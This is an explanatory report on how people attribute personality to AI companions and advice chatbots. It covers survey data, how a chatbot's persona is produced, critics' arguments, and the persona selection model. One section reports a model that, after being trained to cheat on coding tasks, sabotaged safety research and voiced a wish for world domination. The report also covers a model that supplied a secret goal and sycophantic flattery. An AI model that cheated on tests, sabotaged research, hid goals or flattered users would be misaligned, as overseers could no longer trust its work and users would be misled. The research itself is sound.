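# What follows from attributing personality to AI companions and advisers

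## How people use AI for company and advice, and what its personality consists of

An AI chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Their makers market them mostly as assistants for work, study and looking things up. A smaller group, including Replika and Character.AI, offers company. The user picks or designs a character and talks to it as a friend or partner. People ask both kinds of chatbot questions about health, money and family that they might once have taken to a professional or a relative.

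Many users also describe these systems as they would describe a person. They call a companion caring or loyal, and an adviser careful, honest or blunt. Attributing human characteristics to something that is not human is called anthropomorphism, and it creates expectations that may be wrong. For example, someone who thinks an adviser is careful has a reason to check its advice less, but the adviser may not be careful. Users may also never notice a tendency that a system does have, such as flattering them. Researchers disagree about how much damage each mistake does, and about whether the vocabulary of human personality helps people avoid them.

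### How many people, and for what

Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that in May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The number who use one for company is much harder to estimate because it varies with how the question is worded.

The widest survey comes from the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% of the 15- to 22-year-olds surveyed had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. In most countries, those who had used it as a companion were more likely to rate the companionship as middling than as good or bad, but almost half of these users in Australia called it high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Those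 who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, though Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell which leads to which. The survey covered 15,925 people in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August 2026, with support from the Pinterest Impact Fund (*New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate*, 2026). In 14 of the countries, Gallup used online samples that were not random, so the 33% describes the people who answered better than it describes young people in those countries.

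The most quoted figure for US adults is that 27% are "companion users" of AI. It comes from a poll that Elon University in North Carolina designed with help from *The Washington Post*, which published the result in September 2026. The polling firm YouGov questioned internet-using adults online from 18 to 22 May and matched them down to a sample of 4,031 (Rainie and Husser, 2026, *The Rise of AI Companions*). The share was 36% among people aged 18 to 29, 38% among those aged 30 to 49, and 14% among those over 65. The category is broad and, as Newsday explained, includes people who used a chatbot for entertainment as well as those who wanted relationship advice, romantic chat or connection when alone. Of the 1,000 companion users who completed the survey, 66% had used AI for entertainment in the past six months, 38% for personal advice, 32% to discuss feelings and 20% because of loneliness.

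Multiplying those shares by 27% shows that roughly 10% of internet-using adults had gone to a chatbot for personal advice, and roughly 5% out of loneliness. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults a narrower question in February 2026 and got a similar result, with one in ten using chatbots for emotional support or advice. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) gives more of Pew's figures, including 4% who used chatbots for company and 20% of adults under 30 who used them for emotional support or advice. The two polls therefore probably describe much the same behaviour, although their headline figures look far apart.

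Surveys of teenagers differ even more. In a sample of 1,060 US teenagers, Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that 72% had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, told respondents that a companion could be Character.AI or Replika, but also ChatGPT or Claude if they used it as one. The on-screen definition, which co-author Robb reproduces in his slides, included chatting "about your day, interests, or anything on your mind". A teenager who once told ChatGPT about a bad day could reasonably have answered yes. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) asked 13- to 17-year-olds in autumn 2025 whether they had used chatbots for casual conversation, and 16% said they had. Neither figure is wrong, but the 72% is an upper bound based on a loose definition of companionship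 and should not be read as the share of teenagers with an artificial friend.

Advice is the more common use, and the figures for it depend less on how the use is defined. In the Elon poll, as summarized by the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 67% of companion users had asked for advice on health, fitness or lifestyle, 41% had explored major financial questions and 30% legal ones. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, found that 57% of those who used AI had asked it about their health or body, and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Of all the children surveyed, 12% would take a question about their health to a chatbot before an adult, as would 27% of daily users. Insurance Journal (2026) reports a European survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in which 51% found it easy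 to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 68% for friends, 49% for healthcare professionals and 37% for psychologists.

Reliance means acting on a system's output, and over-reliance means acting on it when it is wrong. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) has some of the few figures on how often people go from asking an AI to acting on its answer. In a single week in May, more than a quarter of US adults used AI for medical information, and about as many acted on an AI answer without checking it. The poll could not measure how many of those answers were wrong.

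The stakes are higher still when software makes decisions instead of giving advice. If a clinic let an AI system prescribe for a skin complaint, and a doctor checked only a sample of the prescriptions afterwards, most of the system's choices would take effect before any doctor had seen them, so its tendencies would matter in a way that a search engine's do not.

### Where a chatbot's character comes from

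A language model's persona is the character it presents in conversation. Four layers of work produce it. Suppose someone tells the model that their chest has felt tight since lunch and asks whether to worry.

The developer starts with pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text in books, websites, forums and code. To predict well, the network has to capture how very different writers and characters would continue, such as a nurse, a frightened parent, a quack or the villain of a novel. At this stage it has no settled character. Given the question about the chest, it might continue with a forum reply, a list of further symptoms or the next paragraph of a short story.

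Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant with a particular manner and rules. The developer shows the network many examples of good replies and adjusts it to produce similar ones. Then people or other models compare pairs of replies, and the developer adjusts the network again to make the preferred kind more likely. Some developers also write a description of the character they want and train towards it. (Anthropic's persona selection model is the theory that post-training selects one character from the many that pre-training made available.) The question about the chest now gets a calm answer with warning signs and advice on when to call an ambulance. People often prefer the reply that agrees with them, so training on their choices can have a known side effect called sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant agrees with or flatters users even when this makes its replies less accurate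 or its advice worse.

The operator comes next. This is the company that builds a product on the model, and it may or may not be the developer. It writes instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation and that users normally don't see. These instructions can make the same model a terse triage tool for an insurer or an affectionate companion with a name and a back story, which answers the question about the chest with concern and a pet name.

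The user adds the last layer of personality. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) describe how Replika's customers set an avatar, a name and a type of relationship, while the app's memory of past conversations keeps the relationship continuous. General assistants offer similar settings. Among the companion users in Rainie and Husser's poll, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat or respond to them, 19% had named it and 16% had set personality traits. Memory requires no such effort, because the product stores notes from earlier chats and feeds them into new ones. If a note records that the user is anxious about illness, the answer about the chest may be more soothing, which could be kind or dangerous.

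Pre-training and post-training change the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. The operator and the user only supply text for it to respond to. The personality a user experiences in a companion therefore depends on all of these, and a change in any of them can alter it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles 2026) mentions a well-known example, OpenAI's move to GPT-5 in August 2025, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less sycophantic though its users had changed nothing. In the Elon poll, 55% of companion users had customised nothing, so most of them were talking to a character that companies had chosen for them.

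Companions and advisers are also less distinct than their branding suggests. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, who all used the product for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 people. Some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant and Replika as a writing assistant. These were heavy users recruited online, so the study can't establish how common this is, but it does show that one person can carry the same impression of a chatbot's character from a conversation about loneliness into a question about money.

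### Manner, self-report and disposition

People use the word "personality" for three things that may not match in a machine. *Manner* is how a system sounds, including its tone, warmth and humour. *Self-report* is a model's description of itself, usually in answer to a questionnaire. A *behavioural disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, and it can be established only by observing what the system does.

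A chatbot that gives financial advice may use measured language, full of "it depends" and "do consider", and may answer 5 when asked to rate itself from 1 to 5 on the statement "I avoid unnecessary risks". Neither establishes whether it has a cautious disposition. To test that, someone would describe a few hundred savers with different incomes, ages and debts, ask each time what the saver should do, and count how often the system recommends putting everything into one volatile asset. Doctors who reviewed the imagined clinic's prescriptions one by one would gather the same kind of record, and they could not get that information by studying how the software phrases its questions.

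A disposition can be very narrow, such as recommending a doctor whenever a user mentions a rash. A *personality-like trait* is a broad disposition described in words used for people, such as agreeable, cautious or warm. A system counts as cautious only if it tends to respond cautiously across different subjects, such as rashes, mortgages and quarrels with a landlord.

Psychologists most often describe people's broad dispositions with the Big Five, traits they derived by finding which descriptions tend to go together. The five are openness (a leaning towards new ideas, art and unfamiliar experience), conscientiousness (order, diligence and keeping commitments), extraversion (company, talk and excitement), agreeableness (trust, kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (a proneness to worry, anger and low mood). Psychologists usually measure them with self-report questionnaires, which work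 tolerably well for people because their answers have some connection with how they live. Researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models, but a connection between a model's answers and its behaviour needs separate proof.

### Over-reading and under-reading

A user may or may not attribute a disposition to a system, and the system may or may not have it, which gives four cases.

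| | Companionship | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Present and attributed** (correct) | A user knows that the companion sides with her in every quarrel, and asks a friend as well. | A user has noticed that a chatbot sends people to the doctor for trifles, and allows for it. |
| **Absent but attributed** (over-reading) | A user thinks his companion loyal and expects it to put his interests before its maker's. It has no such tendency. | A user takes a careful tone for careful work and does not check a dose. |
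| **Present but not attributed** (under-reading) | A user takes praise of her poems as a fair opinion. The system praises nearly all poems. | A user takes a list of investments as neutral. The system regularly favours one kind of fund. |
| **Absent and not attributed** (correct) | A user does not expect the companion to worry when he is away, and it does nothing of the kind. | A user does not expect a tax chatbot to warn her of deadlines unasked, and keeps a calendar. |

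*Over-reading* is inferring a trait that the system lacks, or overestimating how strong or consistent a trait is. Dispositions come in degrees, so a chatbot that usually discourages rash decisions may still endorse one in ten. *Under-reading* is failing to notice or allow for a disposition that the system has. A user can easily do both at once, for example by trusting a companion to be loyal and not noticing that it flatters them.

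It is hard to tell from the polls how many people read too much into an AI's personality. In the Elon survey, reported by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 43% of companion users agreed that AI understands them as a person and 36% that it cares about their well-being. One respondent wrote, in the comments collected in the Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), "I trust AI because he’s completely aware of who I am." That respondent is inferring reliability from an impression of character, but the others may not be. In the same poll 45% called AI just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator, and Manoli and colleagues found people who were deeply attached to a chatbot and denied that it had "real" human qualities. "It cares about me" can be a belief about an inner life, a prediction about what the system will do, or a loose way of saying that its replies are kind. Only the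 prediction can be checked against behaviour, and respondents were not asked for one. Factual mistakes are a clearer sign of over-reading. Only 35% of the children in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones, in the survey's own wording, though that wording oversimplifies the facts about current models.

Critics of attributing personality to AI say it leads people to read too much into a system's behavior, because human trait words imply a consistency and a concern for the user that a text-producing system may not have. Defenders say that post-training gives assistants real and fairly general dispositions, and that people who refuse to describe them will read too little into the behavior. The two sides disagree about whether a model's self-reports predict its actions, whether its character persists through long conversations and updates, whether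 a friendly manner makes it seem more reliable than it is, and whether treating a companion as a person harms the user. A British trial of relationship-seeking AI has tested the last question.

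## The case that talking of AI personality misleads people

Critics object that describing AI in human words implies human abilities and motives. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, reject even the everyday remark that a chatbot "told" someone something, because telling implies an ability to communicate and a wish to do so. They draw on the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what needs proving. McDermott advised naming the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that it does some part of understanding. For Bender and Inie, people who call a chatbot a friend or an empathetic ear make the same mistake as that programmer.

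### From manner to motive

Critics seldom set out their central argument step by step. Put as premises, it runs:

1. In people, manner is evidence of motive, because both come from one mind. A nurse who speaks gently to a patient usually wants the patient to get better, and that wish is part of the reason she speaks gently.
2. A chatbot's manner has a separate origin. Its developer trains it to sound gentle because users like gentle replies, whatever the system then recommends.
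3. The usual inference from manner to motive therefore fails for chatbots, and a user who trusts one because it sounds kind has no good reason to.

The claim about people has exceptions, such as con artists. But pretending is hard work for a person, so the inference is right often enough to become a habit. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people carry the habit over to machines because, for most of history, nearly all fluent and responsive language came from people, so it was safe to assume a mind behind the words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the resulting illusion "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

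PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which participants tended to take a chatbot's warmth as a sign of good intentions when little was at stake in a moral situation, but not when the stakes were high. This is somewhat reassuring for advice about serious illness, but less so for companionship, where most conversations are about small things and a user can form an impression over months.

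There is good evidence for the claim that developers train manner separately. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, point out that companies use human workers to steer replies towards a friendly, reassuring and knowledgeable tone. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes researchers retraining five models to sound warmer, so a developer can set out to change manner alone. But the retraining also affected conduct. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the warmer models made more errors, while models retrained to sound colder stayed as accurate as the originals. Manner and conduct are therefore less separate than the argument assumes, but a user who trusts a friendly manner can still be misled, because the friendlier models were less reliable.

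A better objection is that the same training examples often teach both manner and medical advice. An example reply that teaches a model to discuss a tight chest calmly also contains advice on when to call an ambulance, so a calm manner and sound advice may well go together. If they do, manner is some evidence of how a system behaves, and the conclusion should be the more modest one that nobody knows how good that evidence is for a given product until someone has compared its tone with how it has behaved.

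### A habit that experts share

Knowing how a language model works gives less protection than one might expect. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe anthropomorphism as an automatic response that occurs even in people with advanced technical expertise, and they measured its spread in computer science papers. They adapted a method called AnthroScore, which hides the name of a system in a sentence and uses a smaller language model, RoBERTa, to calculate which pronouns would fit the gap:

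$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{human pronouns, such as "she"})}{P(\text{non-human pronouns, such as "it"})}$$

For example, in "the model understands the question", the program removes "the model" and compares the probability of "he" or "she" with that of "it". A score above zero means a human pronoun is more probable. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero.

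Among more than 200,000 computer science papers that mentioned a "system", "network" or "model", the share with anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers about large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In an older collection of more than 50,000 abstracts on language processing, the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022.

These figures measure wording, which is weak evidence of what researchers believe. A single sentence is enough for an abstract to be counted, and the score is the same whether the researcher thinks the model understands or is using shorthand. Part of the rise may also come from changes in the systems. Programs now answer questions and write code, which only people used to do, so even a plain description of them will resemble a description of a person. Ibrahim and Cheng credit human analogies with some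 advances, such as prompting a model to work through a problem step by step, and do not want to abolish them. But they worry that researchers who think of a model as a person stop looking for methods with no human counterpart, such as having it reason in its internal numbers instead of in words.

Two cases from early 2026 are better evidence that experience does not prevent over-reading. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) describes how Reuters asked xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, about sexualised images of young girls that people had generated with it. xAI sent a three-word stock reply. Reuters also found an apology on Grok's account, which Grok had produced after a user prompted it to write a "heartfelt apology", and initially reported it as a statement. Newsweek, CNBC and *The Guardian* then ran stories about an apology or about xAI's work on its safeguards,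 although xAI had issued no such statement.

In the other case, the publishers Hachette and Cengage sued Google for copyright infringement. Their lawyers' complaint quotes output from Gemini to the effect that its training data included a novel by N. K. Jemisin. An author's admission to having read a book would be useful testimony, but a model has no copy of its training data to consult. (One of the law firms replied that the complaint also relies on long word-for-word extracts, which are much better evidence.) In both cases, professionals treated a model's self-report as they would a person's.

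### Who answers for what a chatbot produces

Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, are mainly concerned with responsibility for harm. Many headlines make a chatbot the subject of a verb such as "encouraged", "lied" or "blackmailed". They argue that such language presents the product as an independent agent and draws attention away from the company that designed it, sold it and could have made it safer. Companies have a reason to encourage such language, since it distances them from the harm and makes their products sound more capable.

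Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies the same reasoning to law. A statute under which "AI makes a decision" treats the software producing an output and an institution choosing to act on it as a single event. Suppose the clinic in the earlier example announces that "the AI prescribed a cream". This leaves out who chose the permitted drugs and who let the prescription go out before a doctor had seen it, both of which a harmed patient would need to know.

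EPIC and Brookings support this with examples and reasoning but do not measure how readers assign blame. The Grok headlines fit their account, because those headlines credited a company with contrition it had never expressed. But as Williams and Tobin-Miyaji themselves note, families and others are suing OpenAI and Character.AI over deaths, so years of describing chatbots in human terms have not kept the companies out of court. Trait words can even help a plaintiff. The sentence "The company released a chatbot that flatters people in distress" attributes a disposition to the product and responsibility to its maker. The trouble seems to come more from sentences in which the chatbot is the only actor than from words like "flatters".

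### Goats that compute

De Wynter (2026), in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, argues that the reasoning behind many attributions of human-like traits to language models would also justify attributing those traits to a video game. De Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, built a very small neural network inside the 1999 strategy game. A goat standing on grass represents 0 and a goat on a bridge represents 1. Scripts in the game's map editor move the goats through pens that work as logic gates, which perform a computer's basic operations.

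The network is a perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, with two inputs and a weight for each. For each input, a gate gives 1 if the input matches its weight and 0 if it does not. Another gate gives 1 only if both inputs match their weights. With both weights set to 1, the goats compute the logical operation AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. According to De Wynter's project page, *A Perceptron in Age of Empires II*, the circuit for finding the weights worked in a hardware simulation but was not yet fully scripted in the game.

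Nobody would mistake this for a companion. But de Wynter also proves that an idealised version of the game could run any computation, including a large language model. The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats* describes another version of the thought experiment, in which the 667,000 people of Greater Boston text each other the steps of the calculation. Their combined replies would be the same as the chatbot's, yet few people would say that Boston feels empathy. The impression of empathy must therefore have come from something other than the replies, such as the speed, the smooth prose and the familiar chat window. Anyone who takes a chatbot's replies as proof of empathy has to accept the same replies as proof for Boston and the goats, or say what else they are measuring.

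A reader of Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) replied that if a program is conscious, it should not matter what runs it or how slowly, and so our intuition about Boston is wrong. De Wynter takes no side on whether language models have such attributes, and told 404 Media that the aim was to give a formal proof that people are too quick to see human qualities in other things (*If AI Is Sentient Then So Is ‘Age of Empires II’*).

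The thought experiment also doesn't undermine claims about behavioural dispositions. If a chatbot recommends the same kind of fund to nine savers in ten, a version made of goats would too. De Wynter advises reporting that the model produces a given output under a given condition, which is how one would establish a disposition. So the argument gives little reason to avoid calling a system sycophantic after testing it, though it does count against inferring fear or empathy from a conversation.

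De Wynter also criticises the method of such research. If researchers assume that a model has a trait such as morality and design an experiment around that assumption, a positive result is circular, and a negative one could mean that either the assumption or the experiment is wrong. In a survey of 315 papers from mid-2024 to mid-2026, which de Wynter filtered with GPT-5.2, 57% assumed humanlike traits and 36% concluded that models had them. Of the 47 papers that made such traits their subject, 77% concluded that models had them. Windows Central's *I read this Age of Empires II essay on human attributes* takes the last figure as a sign of confirmation bias. It may be, but sound experiments on traits that really exist would also produce mostly positive results, so one would have to examine the individual designs to tell.

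### Which of these arguments survive

Much of the critics' case is debunking. They explain why a system seems to have a mind in a way that removes the reason to believe it has one. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deflating Deflationism* that the usual debunking arguments do not settle whether any attribution is warranted. Two of the four work at Google, which sells such systems, but their arguments should be judged on their merits.

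The first arguments concern failure. When a model solves a problem and then fails a slight variation, critics conclude that it probably doesn't understand the problem, as they would of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a failure may have another cause. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks rather than as single letters. People fail in similar ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah, and nobody concludes that they can't reason.

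Other debunking arguments start from how a model works. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji write that language models "merely produce the most likely outputs" and therefore cannot understand anything. Grzankowski and colleagues say this argument works only if the mechanical explanation competes with the mental one and is better. Often the two do not compete, just as an account of someone's neurons does not show that she wasn't thirsty when she reached for the glass. The mechanical explanation may not be better either, because "it predicts the next word" fits every possible output and so gives us no way to tell which one to expect. If we instead suppose that a model grasps other people's beliefs, we can at least predict how it will do on new tests of that ability.

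Grzankowski and colleagues conclude in favour of what they call modest inflationism. They think it can be legitimate to attribute beliefs and desires to a language model if these words have a thin meaning, such as an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on behaviour. They are far more cautious about conscious experience. They concede to critics that training on countless human reports of feelings plausibly explains in full why models can produce such reports. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) describes a debunking view of sentience as the received one among scientists. A companion's "I missed you" is therefore very poor evidence that it missed the user. The same caution applies to models' reports of their own traits, and some researchers regard models' questionnaire profiles as artefacts of measurement.

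The modest form of the argument from manner to motive also holds up, since it is an objection to one kind of evidence and leaves open what better evidence might show. EPIC's point about responsibility holds up too, because it concerns how words affect readers and would be true even if the words were accurate. The blanket claim that no mental or trait word could ever apply to a language model does not hold up.

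Grzankowski and colleagues count the widespread habit of describing chatbots in mental terms as evidence that those descriptions are true, though later findings can overturn it. But if Ibrahim and Cheng are right that the habit is automatic, it should count for little. People attributed understanding and empathy to ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that matched patterns in what they typed, so the habit would exist whether or not today's systems had either. This disagreement remains unresolved.

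### What critics would have people say

Bender and Inie recommend describing what people use a system to do, and saying what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". Williams and Tobin-Miyaji would replace "the chatbot changed its mind" with "the chatbot produced inconsistent outputs". Brookings recommends that statutes use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", reserve "decide" for people and institutions, and name the company responsible at each stage. Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, prefers "AI products" to "AI tools" as a reminder that someone is selling them. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson told Ball that after decades of writing about AI, she still has to search her drafts for uses of "AI" as a noun.

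A milder proposal is to keep the mental words but treat them as descriptions of a role. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* discusses this reading, on which "the chatbot is in pain" is acceptable shorthand for "within the fiction, the character is in pain". A Replika user could then still say that her companion loves her, as a reader might say of a character in a novel, without expecting the company's software to act on that love.

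A user of an advice chatbot might write, "My chatbot is careful with money, and it decided that I should keep my savings in cash." A critic would prefer something like "I entered my age and savings into a chatbot that its maker trained to use a measured tone, and the output recommended cash." This version mentions the company, attributes only a tone to the chatbot, and leaves the decision with the saver. It is also longer, and it omits the user's guess, implied by "careful", that the system recommends cash to nearly everyone. The saver would want to know whether that is true. Critics could report it in their own terms ("the output recommended cash for 180 of 200 invented savers"), but only after somebody had run the test.

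## The case that an assistant's character helps predict what it will do

Nobody can test a chatbot on everything its users will ask. A tester who finds that it recommends cash to 180 of 200 invented savers still doesn't know what it will tell someone with a mortgage or someone who has found a lump. Defenders of trait words think these words can help predict some of the untested cases. If a system plays a fairly consistent character, its conduct in one situation is a guide to its conduct in others, and calling it "careful" is a prediction that may turn out right or wrong.

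### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, give the most developed version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They give a name and a precise form to an idea that, as they acknowledge, many others had already discussed. They distinguish the network from "the Assistant", the character whose words the network generates. They think that attributing goals to the network may be a mistake, but that attributing them to the Assistant is as sensible as attributing them to a character in a story.

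Their theory has four steps:

1. The network comes out of pre-training with many guesses about what an assistant in a dialogue might be like, some of them rude or manipulative.
2. Each example in post-training pairs a request with a reply and acts as evidence about the Assistant. Guesses that made the reply likely gain weight, and the others lose it.
3. The result is a narrower range of characters. Chance and the conversation so far still affect which of them appears.
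4. To predict what the system will do, ask what the Assistant would do.

The second step resembles Bayes' rule. If $h$ is a guess about the character, $x$ the request and $y$ the reply, then

$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h)$$

In words, the new weight of a guess about the character is proportional to its old weight times the chance that such a character would give that reply. Marks and colleagues think it somewhat too strong to say that training literally does this calculation. But even as a rough picture, it leads to the unusual prediction that training a model to do one small thing will also change whatever else tends to go with that thing in people.

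### Cheating at code

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, written for general readers, describes what happened when the company trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. The resulting model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination, though the training involved neither.

An example with invented numbers shows why the theory predicts this. Suppose the network starts with 98% of its weight on an honest helper, who would cheat on one task in 100, and 2% on a subversive character, who would cheat on 50 in 100. After one example of cheating, the two have about equal weight (0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, against 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01). After a second, the subversive character has about 98% of the weight. The network then also applies everything else it learned about such people in pre-training, including how they talk about power.

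Anthropic found that it could prevent the wider misconduct by explicitly asking the model to cheat during training. The same calculation explains why. An honest helper who has been asked to cheat is about as likely to do so as a subversive one, so the example barely changes the probability of either character. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. If the network only copied what it practised, the request should have made little difference, because the model practised cheating either way. Anthropic's account gives no rates, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

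### Evidence from other models and from inside the network

Other experiments also found that training a model on one kind of text changed its behavior in other situations. Marks and colleagues cite models that expressed a wish to harm people after researchers trained them to write insecure code. A model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said there were 38 US states. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told that it was Pangolin, it responded in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin's replies.

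The evidence from ordinary behaviour is weaker. Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. A critic could accept both examples, since a program that imitates human text will sometimes claim to have a body. In a stranger example, researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning so that it mentioned hiding a secret goal, and the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged that goal, and conclude that it came from stories about AI.

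Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside the networks that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or sarcasm. Strengthening a pattern makes the Assistant show more of the trait, and the same pattern is active when the network reads about people who have the trait. In GPT-4o, a pattern that controls much of the misconduct learned from narrow training also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotions were equally easy to read from networks before and after post-training, which is what one would expect if post-training mostly selects from what is already there. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate the support for the theory.

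*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a study in which researchers had three models play 275 characters, from librarian to demon, and recorded the models' internal activity. In one model, just four of the thousands of dimensions in the network's activity accounted for 70% of the variation between characters. In the other two, it took 8 and 19. If characters differ mainly along a few dimensions, a broad trait word such as "helpful" may refer to something quite general in the network. But this is one study of fairly small models.

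*Story Imprinting* (2026) supports the view that character matters but raises a problem for the persona selection model. Researchers trained the model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people. In half the stories, a helpful character had an odd habit, such as talking about bees when told not to do something. In the other half, a dismissive character had a different habit, such as talking about crows. In later chats, the Assistant showed the helpful character's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%, so it took on more from the characters it resembled. But the theory's rule is to ask what sort of character would give the reply in each training example to that request. Almost any obliging assistant will write a story when asked, so it is not obvious why the habits of people in the story should spread to the assistant that wrote it. *Story Imprinting* acknowledges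 that its results "may conflict" with the theory.

### Whether the character has a mind

None of this requires the Assistant to have a mind, though Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that it plausibly has one. They start from interpretationism, which they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a thing has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it yields predictions of its behaviour that are accurate, robust and simple enough to use, and does so better than a description of its parts. They try to show what follows from interpretationism rather than to prove it.

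In the film *Cast Away*, Chuck is stranded on an island and befriends a volleyball that he calls Wilson. Physics is enough to predict everything Wilson does, so giving it a personality adds nothing. If Chuck's brother joined him and each forecast Wilson's behaviour from its supposed personality, without conferring, they would have no reason to agree. By contrast, two users who forecast whether a chatbot will refuse a request will find out from its reply whether they were wrong.

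Keeling and Street accept that being able to predict a character's behavior by attributing a mind to it does not show that it has one. In a game of Dungeons & Dragons, a player can predict a ruthless queen's next move from her desire for order at court, but the only mind involved is that of the woman playing her. Thinking about that woman predicts the queen's moves just as well, and it still works when she drops the role to argue about the rules. The argument for chatbots therefore depends on there being no player behind the character. Keeling and Street say that the network has no unified psychology that could be the player, partly because several copies or versions of a model may produce successive replies in one conversation. They also cite the finding of Marks and colleagues that a trained model given text outside a dialogue often just continues it as computer code or some other document.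 This is the weakest step in the argument, because Marks and colleagues think that little can be concluded from such observations.

The conclusion is limited in other ways too. A model told only "You are a pirate" may be easier to explain as a text predictor following an instruction. The argument does not show that any character is conscious. And someone who rejects interpretationism can still use trait words to predict what a chatbot will do.

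In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) sorts the possible positions by whether these systems have mental states and whether users may appropriately attribute such states to them.

| Framework | Do they have mental states? | May users attribute them? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindless machines | No | No | A description of the mechanism does not rule out a psychological one |
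| Mere roleplayers | No | Yes, as with characters in fiction | An actor's real intentions explain a role, and here there may be no actor |
| Minimal cognitive agents | Yes, some beliefs, desires and intentions, in a limited degree | Yes, for those states | The same reasoning might give beliefs to a chess computer |

Bender and Inie are close to the first position. Marks and colleagues, with their comparison to fiction, are nearest the second, though they leave open what the network itself is. Keeling and Street hold a version of the third, which Shevlin also favours. To the objection about chess computers, Shevlin replies that their "beliefs" concern one game, whereas a language model's cover nearly every subject and can combine to guide action. (Shevlin, Keeling and Street are also three of the four authors of *Deflating Deflationism*, so their agreement is not that of independent witnesses.)

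Shevlin distinguishes between shallow and deep mental states. Belief and desire are relatively shallow, because people attribute them mostly from behaviour. Pain and nausea are deep, because the words also imply a particular kind of body or mechanism. By this standard, a pattern of cautious recommendations is enough to call an adviser cautious, but calling a companion hurt takes much more evidence than a hurt reply. Shevlin also doubts that users can treat companions as fiction for long, since the makers of apps such as Replika often design them to break down that detachment.

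### Which thing is careful?

A saver who finds a chatbot careful on Monday may want the same adviser on Tuesday. Whether she gets it depends on what exactly was careful, and Beckmann and Butlin examine several possible answers. They disagree with critics who think that only the transcript continues through a conversation.

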